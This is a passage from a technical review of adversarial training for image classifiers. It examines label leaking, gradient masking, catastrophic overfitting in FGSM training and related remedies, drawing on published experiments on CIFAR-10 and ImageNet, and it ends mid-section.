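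| Length of the step | Change in margin | Margin of image A | Margin of image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | −3 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 3.27 | −2.18 | −5.18 (wrong) | −1.18 (wrong) |
| 5.66 | 0 | −3 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 8 (FGSM) | +8 | 5 (right) | 9 (right) |

On these two images, clean accuracy is 50% and accuracy under FGSM is 100%. The attack likewise corrects any clean error with a margin between −8 and 0. The model classifies the attacked version of image A correctly because the attack used the true label and moved the image to where the score favours that label, not because the model has learned more about what the image shows.

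Image A also meets the definition of a leaked label. Suppose its true class is $+1$ but the model predicts $-1$. The predicted-label attack would use $-1$ and push the image the other way, to $s = +8$. The score would fall by 8, from −3 to −11, and the prediction would stay wrong. The model therefore classifies the image correctly only when the attack uses the true label.

An attacker can exploit this by running FGSM with the wrong label. For image B, this lowers the margin from 1 to −7, the largest drop possible within the budget. So the curved score doesn't protect the model from an attacker who can choose any allowed change, and high accuracy under ordinary FGSM hides this weakness.

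The toy model also suggests why iterative attacks remove the effect. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of size 1, with ten steps at a budget of 8. In the toy model, such an attack moves the input by 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units, where the slope has reversed, and then alternates between 3 and 4. It finishes at 4, which lowers the margin by 2, enough to make the model misclassify image B. The perturbation is as predictable as FGSM's, with the same pattern at half the strength and the sign still set by the label. The leaking disappears because the attack responds to the change in slope, so more varied perturbations are not needed to explain the result for a fixed model. Variety may still matter during training, when the model can adapt to the perturbations that the iterative attack produces.

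The curve in this example is invented, and it shows only that label leaking is possible, not that training produces it. A deep network's gradient also differs from image to image, so each class has no single pattern, and on ImageNet the alteration would have to help the model choose among 1,000 classes. The toy model's dip is also too wide. At a test budget of 2, its margin would fall by 1.75, whereas the attack was already helping the ImageNet model. For the example to match, the ImageNet model's loss would have to come back down much closer to the clean image.

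Experiments on CIFAR-10 networks show such a dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, examined a network trained on FGSM with a budget of 8 after it had lost its robustness to PGD. Its accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM step, or 1.6 units, and then rose as the step grew longer. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, also found images that, like image B, the network classified correctly after the full step but misclassified after a shorter one. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, found images like image A when they sorted training images by the network's answers before and after the attack. Once the network had lost its robustness, the attack corrected its answers on most of the images that it misclassified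 when clean. They called this label flipping.

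## Does the model learn to make the attack harmless?

Kurakin and colleagues attributed label leaking to what the attack adds to the image. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues looked at how training changes the attack. The attack is computed from the model's own gradient, so every weight update also changes later attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that single-step training can reach a low loss by weakening the attack, so a low training loss doesn't show that the model could withstand a stronger one.

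### The degenerate minimum

The min-max objective calls for weights at which even the worst allowed change leaves the loss low. Single-step training replaces that worst change with $\delta_1(\theta)$, the change that one gradient step produces at the current weights, and minimises

$$L(\theta,\; x+\delta_1(\theta),\; y).$$

This quantity is small if the loss is low everywhere within the budget, in which case the model is really robust. It is also small if the loss is high somewhere within the budget but following the gradient at the original image doesn't lead there. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

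A tiny ripple in the loss can be enough to produce it. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss at a steady rate $w$, so that an attack with a budget of 16 could gain $16w$ from it. Now add a narrow ripple near the pixel's original value, so that moving the pixel by $\delta$ changes the loss by

$$w\delta\,\big(1-2e^{-4\delta^2}\big).$$

The ripple changes the loss by at most $0.43w$ and is nearly zero two units away, but it reverses the slope at $\delta = 0$ from $w$ to $-w$. FGSM therefore darkens the pixel by 16 and lowers the loss by $16w$. An attack with two steps of 8 darkens the pixel, measures the true slope there, and then brightens the pixel back to its original value, leaving the loss unchanged. An attack that first moves the pixel by 8 in a random direction measures the true slope on its first gradient step. It then brightens the pixel by 8 and ends at either 0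 or 16, raising the loss by $8w$ on average.

In the toy model of label leaking, the gradient at the clean image pointed in a harmful direction, but the full step went too far. Here the gradient itself points in the wrong direction. If ripples reversed its sign at about half of the pixels, the harm from changing the other pixels would be roughly cancelled, and FGSM would do little more harm than random noise.

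Training can end up at the degenerate minimum, but the existence of that minimum doesn't explain how training would reach it. Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, so the gradient doesn't directly reward making the next attack weaker.

### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack. The model showed no sign of label leaking. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images altered by that attack at a budget of 16, so the attack did at least some harm.

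They first compared a one-step attack with a strong multi-step attack and found that one step was a poor approximation before adversarial training and a much worse one after it. One step reached 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks changed every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.02 would mean that they moved 51% of the pixels in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance.

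They then built a new single-step attack. It moves every pixel by 8 in a random direction, computes the gradient at that point, and steps toward the least likely class with the remaining 8 units of the budget. The table shows the error rates on 10,000 test images.

| Attack toward the least likely class | Gradient computations | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
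| Random start, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random start raised the error rate by about 10 points on the ordinary model and 38 on the adversarially trained one. On the trained model, it also caused more errors than the two-step attack, with half as many gradients. A random first move therefore helped the attacker more than a move along the model's gradient, as in the ripple example. Inception ResNet v2, a larger network trained in the same way, showed a weaker effect. Its error rate rose from 21.4% to 37.5% with the random start and to 41.6% with two steps.

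This is gradient masking, where harmful changes exist within the budget but the model's gradients no longer point to them. The effect varied across images. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular directions that aligned with the gradient and caused an error. At budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others they found more than 90, so the gradient still pointed to harmful changes on those images. They also found masking in small MNIST networks they had trained on predicted-label attacks.

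### Attacks that fail on other models too

The error rate under the training attack might also be low because the model has learned to resist a kind of perturbation that would still fool other networks. Transferred attacks can distinguish the two explanations, because a strong perturbation that this model resists should still cause errors in other networks.

One-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model did less harm to other models than those computed on undefended models. The ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 36.4% with the trained model's perturbations, compared with 43.8% with those from an undefended Inception v4. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of 30.8% with the trained model's perturbations and 38.0% with those from either of two undefended models. Inception ResNet v2 misclassifies 19.6% of clean images, so the trained model's perturbations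 added about 11 percentage points of error, compared with about 18 for the others.

Perturbations normally transfer because different networks learn to rely on similar patterns, so a perturbation that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the others. But a small ripple in the loss close to a training image is specific to one network's weights, so a step that follows it has little effect on any other network.

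In the opposite direction, perturbations from undefended models gave the trained model error rates of 35% to 36%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations from its own gradients. An attacker without access to the trained model's weights therefore did better than one who used the same one-step attack with access to them. Kurakin and colleagues had expected the model's robustness to one-step attacks to carry over to transferred ones, but much of it didn't.

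### Training on attacks from fixed models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. For each batch, the program chooses at random between the model in training and a few models trained earlier, and uses the chosen model's gradients for the attack. The earlier models' weights stay fixed, so the new model can't weaken their attacks by distorting its own loss and has to classify the altered images correctly.

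They tested the resulting models with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For Inception v3 with two fixed models, the worst of these attacks produced an error rate of 34.0%, compared with 40.8% after ordinary single-step adversarial training. Error on clean inputs rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. The one-step attack's share of the multi-step loss also recovered, from 7% to 13%, and to 18% with a third fixed model. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst-case error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%.

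Ensemble training did not make the model robust to an attacker who has its weights. Under the random-start and multi-step white-box attacks, error rates stayed close to those of the earlier model. The gains against transferred attacks also shrank as those attacks improved. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues note that a 2020 attack cut the accuracy of their best ensemble-trained model to 22%.

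They also trained a network on MNIST with their random-start attack. It reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18% under 20-step PGD. At the time, single-step training seemed unlikely to produce robust networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues reopened the question in 2020 with their random start. They also tracked the failed runs from epoch to epoch and found that plain FGSM training worked at first, which had not been visible in the final scores. The model became reasonably robust to PGD, but then, over a couple of epochs, its PGD accuracy fell to 0% while its FGSM accuracy rose. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

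In catastrophic overfitting, the model overfits to an attack rather than to a set of images, and the collapse appears on both the training and test images. Robust overfitting is a slower decline in multi-step training, in which accuracy under attack falls on the test images but keeps rising on the training images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and report that models also lose these features in catastrophic overfitting.

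Wong and colleagues blame the narrow range of perturbations. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$, or by 0 where the gradient is zero, so the model never trains on anything in between. It can then learn a decision boundary that is robust only at those values. The random start that Tramèr and colleagues used has the same limitation, because two moves of 8, each in either direction, leave every pixel changed by 0 or 16.

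This account also explains why doubling the step size undid the benefit of a random start. With a budget of 8, the noise lies between −8 and 8. A step of 16 always moves a pixel to the edge of that range or past it, and clipping then sets its perturbation to exactly −8 or 8. A step of 8 leaves about half of the pixels short of the edge, and a step of 10 leaves about three in eight. A step of 10 worked slightly better than a step of 8, with 46% accuracy under PGD instead of 44%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as noise, at 42%, so the start doesn't have to be random as long as it isn't zero.

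Running PGD on the finished models gives more direct evidence. PGD moved most pixels close to the edge of the allowed range on a robust model, but on a collapsed model many of the changes fell between the edges, at values it had not been trained on.

However, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that this pattern appears late. They restarted an FGSM run just before its collapse and tested it batch by batch. From about batch 140 to batch 392, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, while FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length all became less harmful to about the same degree, because the gradient direction had stopped working as an attack. The shortest steps became the most damaging only after that. In this run, a boundary robust only at full-size steps formed after the model had lost its robustness, so it can't have caused the loss.

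Results from another single-step attack, one-step DeepFool, support the same conclusion. This attack estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the image only slightly farther than that. Models that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained on it also collapsed, but longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones throughout, and the attack failed because its steps became too short. The two kinds of training distorted the model differently, but in both cases the attack used in training became almost harmless.

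One remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch at the end of each epoch and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, plain FGSM training reached 39% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71%, compared with 85% for a run that used a random start and finished normally. Later methods try to prevent the collapse instead. The approaches *SORA* reviews include adding more noise, penalising abnormal adversarial examples and adjusting the step size during training.

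### Weight drift

The most detailed record of a collapse so far comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8, and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Most of the change took place between two neighbouring checkpoints:

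| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Before the collapse, one gradient step approximated PGD well, much better than it ever did on the ImageNet models. Afterwards, the directions of the single step and the PGD perturbation were unrelated. This agrees with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who found FGSM steps of every length harmless at this stage. Clean accuracy rose because, with a harmless attack, the network was in effect training on clean images. The cosine between the two directions fell from about 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, but checking once per epoch would miss this warning. A weak test would miss the collapse itself, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

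Pan then asked why training doesn't correct the problem. The program kept a moving average of the weights. After each update, the new average was 99.95% the old average and 0.05% the new weights. The averaged model kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan tested models along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, rebuilding the FGSM images at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path, but on the paths that ended after the collapse, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

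According to Pan, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss. The gradient has almost no component in that direction, so it neither causes the drift nor corrects it. Random variation from batch to batch can then move the weights out of the robust region. The model has left a good solution with almost no increase in training loss, rather than finding a better one, as the idea of a degenerate minimum might suggest.

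The measurements of the collapse are convincing, but the explanation is less well supported. The average changes so slowly that the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it, so it would have survived those batches whatever was moving the weights. The loss also had little room to change. Pan trained with heavily smoothed labels, which under the standard formula set the target probability for the true class to 64%. This keeps the loss above about 1.44, while a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. A change of 7.5% is about a sixth of that range.

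The argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan concludes that in plain FGSM training it does, and that the drift is strong enough to eventually move the average too. The detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, so something other than random variation must have been moving the weights in those runs. A steady tendency to weaken the attack is still a possible cause.

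### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their moving average when robustness drops. After each epoch, the program runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and makes the replacement if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. Pan adds this check to a single-step method with extra loss terms that keep the logits of clean and attacked images close together.

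Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of strong attacks. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.5%. The best earlier single-step method in the comparison reached 50.1%. Multi-step training with averaged weights also reached 50.5% but took about twice as long to train. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.2%, compared with 26.9% for the multi-step method.

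Most of these results are weak evidence about the reset, because it happened in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and none of the CIFAR-100 runs. Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison between two runs that were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the program reset the weights at the first bad epoch, and the model finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, it reset them one epoch later, after some of the damage had already affected the average, and the model finished at 7.9%.

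Pan acknowledges three limits. Four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The check would have missed one failed run, because accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while it fell on the test set. The reset also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38%, about what averaging the weights achieves without a reset.

### How this differs from label leaking

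Catastrophic overfitting is a collapse during training in a model's accuracy under a strong attack, and its definition doesn't involve labels. Label leaking occurs when a model's accuracy over a whole test set is higher under a weak attack that uses the true label than on clean examples. A single checkpoint is enough to show it.

Label leaking and collapse can therefore occur separately. Goodfellow's MNIST classifier leaked labels, and nobody reported a collapse. A model can also collapse without leaking labels, because its FGSM accuracy can jump and still stay below its clean accuracy. The ImageNet model that Tramèr and colleagues examined shows neither effect, since its accuracy under the training attack was below its clean accuracy and there is no record that it was ever robust to multi-step attacks. It does show gradient masking, so choosing a target that avoided visible label leaking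 did not keep the attack effective. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which had no robustness to PGD, did leak labels. It may also have collapsed during training, but whether it lost its robustness or never had any can't be determined from its final scores.

A harmless attack would explain why accuracy under FGSM comes close to clean accuracy, but not why it goes higher, which requires the perturbation to help the model. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger added to the image. A perturbation can work as a trigger for the correct class only if it carries information about that class, which experiments with random labels can test.

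## Does the perturbation carry the label?

A collapsed model can resist FGSM because the perturbation no longer affects its predictions, or because the perturbation itself indicates the right class. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for the second explanation. They think the network has learned to recognise a pattern that its own weights produce, and they call this self-fitting. Earlier work had mostly treated the perturbations as meaningless after a collapse.

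An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, the weights and a label. He and colleagues call the part that comes from the image data-information and the part that comes from the network self-information. The label affects the self-information because it determines which output weights enter the gradient. In terms of the logits, the gradient is $J^\top(p-e_y)$, and replacing the label $y$ with another label $r$ adds

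$$\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_r$$

to it. An experimenter can therefore keep the image and the weights fixed, change only the label, and see whether the prediction changes with it.

### The random-label test

He and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs, once with a budget of 8 and once with 16. They turned off weight decay, which normally pulls the weights toward zero, to make the collapse occur reliably. It occurred in epoch 23 with a budget of 8 and in epoch 10 with a budget of 16.

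After every epoch, they gave each image a label $r$ drawn at random from the ten classes and attacked it using that label:

$$x^{\text{rand}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, r)\big)$$

They then counted how often the model predicted $r$.

This step raises the loss on $r$, so in a normal model it makes $r$ less likely. If $r$ is a wrong class, the step is the exact reverse of a targeted attack toward $r$. With class 3 as the random label, the logit weights in the three-class example are $(0.90, 0.08, -0.98)$, which push the model toward the true class and away from class 3.

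If the perturbation has no effect, the model keeps its clean prediction, which matches a random label $r$ 10% of the time. The step is meant to make $r$ less likely, so an attack that works brings this rate below 10%. A rate well above 10% means the model predicts $r$ because the perturbation came from $r$.

After the collapse, the model predicted the random label on up to about 40% of the training images with a budget of 8, and on more than 90% with a budget of 16. He et al. saw similar results on test images. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, also began to predict the random labels soon after it collapsed.

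Some of these matches are uninformative, because one random label in ten is the true one and the collapsed model already classifies about 99% of images correctly under ordinary FGSM. When the random label was wrong, the model predicted it on about a third of the images with a budget of 8 and on roughly nine in ten with a budget of 16. With the larger budget, the perturbation nearly always affects the prediction more than the image does. An attacker who has the weights could make this model predict almost any class with a single gradient computation, by running ordinary FGSM with that class as the label.

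The result for a budget of 8 is less clear. He and colleagues describe self-fitting as a state in which the prediction depends only on the perturbation. If that were the case here, the model would predict wrong labels about as often as true ones, but when the image and the perturbation conflicted, the prediction usually matched the image. The test may also understate the effect, because the network trained only on perturbations that push it away from the true class, while a wrong label usually produces a perturbation that pushes it toward the true class.

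The network may learn to respond to the label after it has lost its robustness, which would agree with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch record of a collapse. Accuracy under PGD fell suddenly, while the share of random labels that the model predicted grew gradually over the epochs that followed. This timing raises a doubt about He and colleagues' suggestion that self-fitting could be a main cause of catastrophic overfitting.

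### One channel and the length of the step

He et al. also looked for the part of the network that responds to the perturbation. The first layer of ResNet-18 applies 64 filters to the image, each producing one channel. They measured how much each channel varied across all the FGSM training images. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, and many hardly varied at all.

They then removed the channel with the highest variance. In the collapsed network trained with a budget of 8, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy stayed within half a point of 75.9%. Removing the highest-variance channel from a network that had not collapsed lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 2.6 points. In the WideResNet, whose first layer has just 16 channels, the removal cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.5% to 7.1% but also cut clean accuracy from 79.2% to 68.8%.

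So a small part of the collapsed network makes it handle FGSM images differently from clean ones, but the experiment doesn't show that this part responds to the label. If the part only distorted the gradient, removing it would also let FGSM find harmful changes again, and accuracy under an attack on the pruned network would fall in the same way. The random-label test is better evidence because a distorted gradient alone can't explain why the prediction follows the label.

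He and colleagues also varied the length of the step. Using one test image and the network trained with a budget of 16, they computed ten FGSM perturbations, one for each class. Short steps could still make the network misclassify the image. Near the full budget, each perturbation raised the probability of the class whose label had produced it, even when that label was wrong. An image in the WideResNet experiment showed the same fall and rise. This is the dip seen in the toy model of label leaking, and here it also occurs for wrong labels. Each plot covers only one image, but the random-label test confirms the result at the full budget on the whole dataset.

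### Why more steps may not help

Many remedies for catastrophic overfitting make the training perturbations more varied, usually by changing the starting point. He et al. tried an extreme version with a perturbation budget of 16. They ran seven steps of PGD to find a starting point that was already harmful, then took the single FGSM step from there. Training was less stable than with an ordinary start, and the network sometimes regained its robustness but still lost it in the end. They conclude that a better start isn't enough when the budget is large, and that training also needs a penalty that keeps the network from relying on the perturbation.

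After a collapse, the gradient at a clean image is nearly perpendicular to the gradient at a copy with random noise. A penalty that aligns these two gradients can prevent the collapse. Aligning the gradient at the clean image with the one at the FGSM image does not prevent it, according to He and colleagues. Their explanation is that the FGSM image already contains the self-information, so the network can satisfy the penalty and still use that information.

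Multi-step training can collapse too, as He and colleagues found when they trained networks on PGD with a budget of 16, varying the number and size of the steps. When the step size was 12 or more, adding steps did not prevent the collapse. For a fixed number of steps, increasing the step size at first improved robustness, then led to robust overfitting and finally to catastrophic overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had found no label leaking with iterative attacks, but they used a step size of 1.

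The toy model suggests why extra steps can be useless. With a budget of 16 and steps of 12, the attack moves 12 units to a point where the slope is reversed, then moves back to the clean image, and repeats this for as long as it runs. The margin at the far point is 1.5 higher than at the clean image, so the attack does no harm wherever it stops. However, the curve is invented, and the multi-step experiments measured robustness, not the response to random labels. Those experiments show that large steps can cause a collapse, but not that the label is responsible.

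### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model behaves normally on clean images but predicts that label whenever the trigger is present. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that a collapsed network contains two pathways, one for the image and one for the perturbation. Zhao's group then developed this into a comparison with backdoors in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In catastrophic overfitting, the trigger comes from the network's own gradient rather than from an attacker, and the training program adds it to the images.

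Zhao and colleagues looked for separate pathways by comparing the perturbations of different classes in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16. At epoch 5, while the network was still robust, each class had its own distribution of perturbations. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped completely, and the measured distance between them was zero. Zhao and colleagues infer that a pathway unrelated to the image's content now dominates the gradient.

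This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a trigger. If the perturbations had the same distribution for every class, a perturbation alone would contain no information about the class, though it could still reveal the class in combination with the image. Zhao and colleagues argue instead that the perturbation has a small component that is the same for all images of a class and differs between classes, and that other patterns hide this component in the comparison.

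They tested for this component by keeping a running average of the perturbations for each class. After each batch, they updated it to 90% of the old average plus 10% of the batch average. They then added a term to the training loss that favored perturbations that differed from their class average. With a random start, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 0% after the unmodified training and 21.0% after the modified training. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 76.6% to 44.2%, so the attack had become effective again. The extra term prevented the collapse in all eight combinations of two training methods, two networks and two datasets.

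Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Many extra loss terms prevent catastrophic overfitting, and this one could work by making the perturbations more varied. They also found that perturbations within a class resembled each other less in FGSM training than in PGD training, which counts against a fixed pattern for each class. The network's predictions on the altered images were more uniform in FGSM training, however.

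A more direct test would be to add a perturbation computed on one image to a different image and see what the network predicts. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting the triggers to future work, but *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports this kind of transfer. After a collapse, label information from certain images greatly increased the chance that a network would classify other images as the intended class. Some of the signal must therefore be independent of the image. Only certain images had this effect, which suggests that the rest of the signal depends on the image.

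The simpler of two remedies suggested by the backdoor comparison is to train a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch before returning to adversarial training. With the random-start method, updating all the weights during that epoch kept all three runs stable, at about 22% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Updating only the early layers failed in all three. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back, much as He and colleagues found that removing the dominant channel and continuing to train restored robustness for only some epochs.

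Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer, and the other remedy penalises these. It kept all three runs stable, with 22.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not keep training stable.

Zhao and colleagues then tried the penalty on data known to contain label patterns. They used CIFAR-10 images with a fixed perturbation for each class, designed to make the images useless for training. A network trained normally on these images learns the patterns, and with a budget of 6 it classified only 10.1% of clean images correctly. Adding the penalty raised this to 86.5%. With a budget of 8, however, clean accuracy was only 46.6% with the penalty, compared with 86.3% with adversarial training. The penalty can evidently stop a network from relying on weak label patterns, which makes it more plausible, though not certain, that it prevents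 a collapse for the same reason.

### Sorting the published accuracies

If the attack is harmless and carries no label signal, a collapsed model's accuracy under FGSM should be close to its clean accuracy, and with ten classes its predictions should match random labels about 10% of the time. A label signal can raise both figures.

The next table compares the accuracies of models that did well under FGSM. The models from Zhao and colleagues had a random start, and each is the final model from its run.

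| Model | Budget | Clean | Under FGSM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | 76.6% | 88.7% | +12.1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 90.3% | 95.1% | +4.8 |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.9% | 99.3% | +23.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 80.8% | 76.6% | −4.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 16 | 81.2% | 80.3% | −0.9 |
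| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 16 | 39.4% | 47.4% | +8.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 16 | 50.3% | 50.0% | −0.3 |

The model in He et al. fits the label explanation on both counts, because its accuracy rises greatly and it responds clearly to random labels. The ImageNet model and the model in Mądry et al. fit the explanation on accuracy. The label flipping that Gui et al. observed is the same kind of evidence.

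Zhao and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 model looks more like the harmless case, although its small drop in accuracy under FGSM can't rule out a label signal. FGSM lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, while ten steps of PGD lowered it to zero. Accuracy can fall even when labels leak, if the attack causes more new errors than the leaked labels correct, as happened with Goodfellow's MNIST classifier. Zhao and colleagues also report that, on the training images, collapsed models were at least as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. A random-label test on this model would be more informative.

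Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images can also be a misleading sign of label leaking. The CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 gained 8 points under FGSM, but its accuracy on images with only random noise was 52.4%, 13 points above clean accuracy and 5 above its accuracy under FGSM. The noise contains no information about the label. This network had trained only on altered images and had apparently become worse at classifying unaltered ones, so almost any alteration of the right size may have helped. At least for models that never train on clean images, comparing FGSM with noise of a similar size would be a fairer test than comparing it with clean images. The noise comparison matters less for Kurakin and colleagues' model, which trained mostly on clean images.

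A harmless perturbation can still change what the network trains on, which also weakens one of He and colleagues' arguments against the harmless-attack explanation. They argue that training with a meaningless perturbation should amount to training on clean images, yet clean accuracy is low after a collapse, especially with a budget of 16. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports this pattern in FGSM-trained WideResNets. At budgets of 8, 12 and 16, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%, while their clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 80.2% and then 74.6%. The fall shows that the perturbation affects what the network learns, but not that it carries the label.

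### How the two explanations fit together

The explanations are compatible. If a full FGSM step helps the model even though harmful changes exist within the budget, the gradient at the clean image doesn't point to them. Label leaking in a non-robust model is therefore always a case of gradient masking. But gradient masking can also occur without label leaking, as it does in the ImageNet model trained on the least-likely-class attack.

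The two effects can also occur one after the other. Pan describes the attack at the end of the collapse as having no effect, but the network could later learn to use any regular pattern the attack still adds to each image. The gradual rise in responses to random labels that He and colleagues reported fits this order. Pan's measurements are also weak evidence for it, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose above the clean accuracy measured just after the collapse. However, clean accuracy was still rising, so the gap may only reflect when Pan took the two measurements.

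A third possibility is that each effect occurs on some of the images. With a perturbation budget of 8, He and colleagues' network predicted about a third of the wrong labels. On the other images, the perturbation may have been harmless or carried a signal too weak to outweigh the images' content.

Neither explanation accounts for why models trained with attacks that started from the clean image gained accuracy under FGSM, while most of those trained with a random start did not. A random start might make the label pattern less regular and harder to learn. But the experiments also differ in budget, weight decay and training schedule, and no controlled comparison separates these factors.

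The cause of the initial loss of robustness is also open. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that it begins when the gradient becomes concentrated in a few pixels. They measure this with a participation ratio, which estimates how many of the $d$ pixel values contribute substantially to the gradient $g$:

$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}\right)^2$$

The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is $\sqrt{\text{PR}_1/d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if nearly all of the gradient lies in 30 of them, the cosine is only about 0.1. FGSM still changes the other pixels by the full budget, though they hardly affect the loss. The changes to those pixels might contain a pattern that the network could use to identify the label, but Mehouachi and Jabari's explanation doesn't depend on such a pattern.

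They found that the participation ratio dropped sharply at the start of a collapse. They also found that single-step training stayed stable when they limited the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. However, the stable run used a length limit of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, while an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 has a length of about 443. The perturbation in the stable run was therefore about one-fourteenth as long, which alone could explain why training didn't collapse.

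## Does attacking the predicted label fix the problem?

If a model can use the true label hidden in a perturbation, an obvious remedy is to keep that label out of the attack. The predicted-label attack replaces it with $\hat y$, the class that the model predicts for the clean image:

$$x^{\text{pred}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat y)\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues proposed attacking the predicted label instead of the true label when measuring robustness. For training, they recommended a single-step attack toward the least likely class or a random class. Tramèr and colleagues later also trained on predicted-label attacks, and two attack libraries use the predicted label by default.

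### What the substitution changes

The two attacks produce the same image whenever the model classifies the clean image correctly, so they differ only on its mistakes. Suppose that a model gives three classes the probabilities $p = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ and that class 1 is the true one. The model wrongly predicts class 2, and the attacks put these weights on the logits:

| Label in the attack | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 (predicted) | Class 3 |
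|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Predicted label | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The true-label attack widens class 2's lead over class 1, the right answer. The predicted-label attack pushes class 2 down and puts two thirds of the upward push on class 1. If an attacker could change the logits directly, adding about 2.5 times the second row would make the logits for classes 1 and 2 equal, and adding more would correct the mistake.

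The correction depends on the true class being the runner-up. If $p = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$ and the true class is 1, class 3 gets a larger push than class 1 and overtakes class 2 first, so the prediction is still wrong. A collapsed network may not change its prediction. The networks that He and colleagues tested often predicted whichever class was used to compute the FGSM perturbation, so a perturbation computed from a wrong prediction could reinforce it.

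### What happens to measured accuracy

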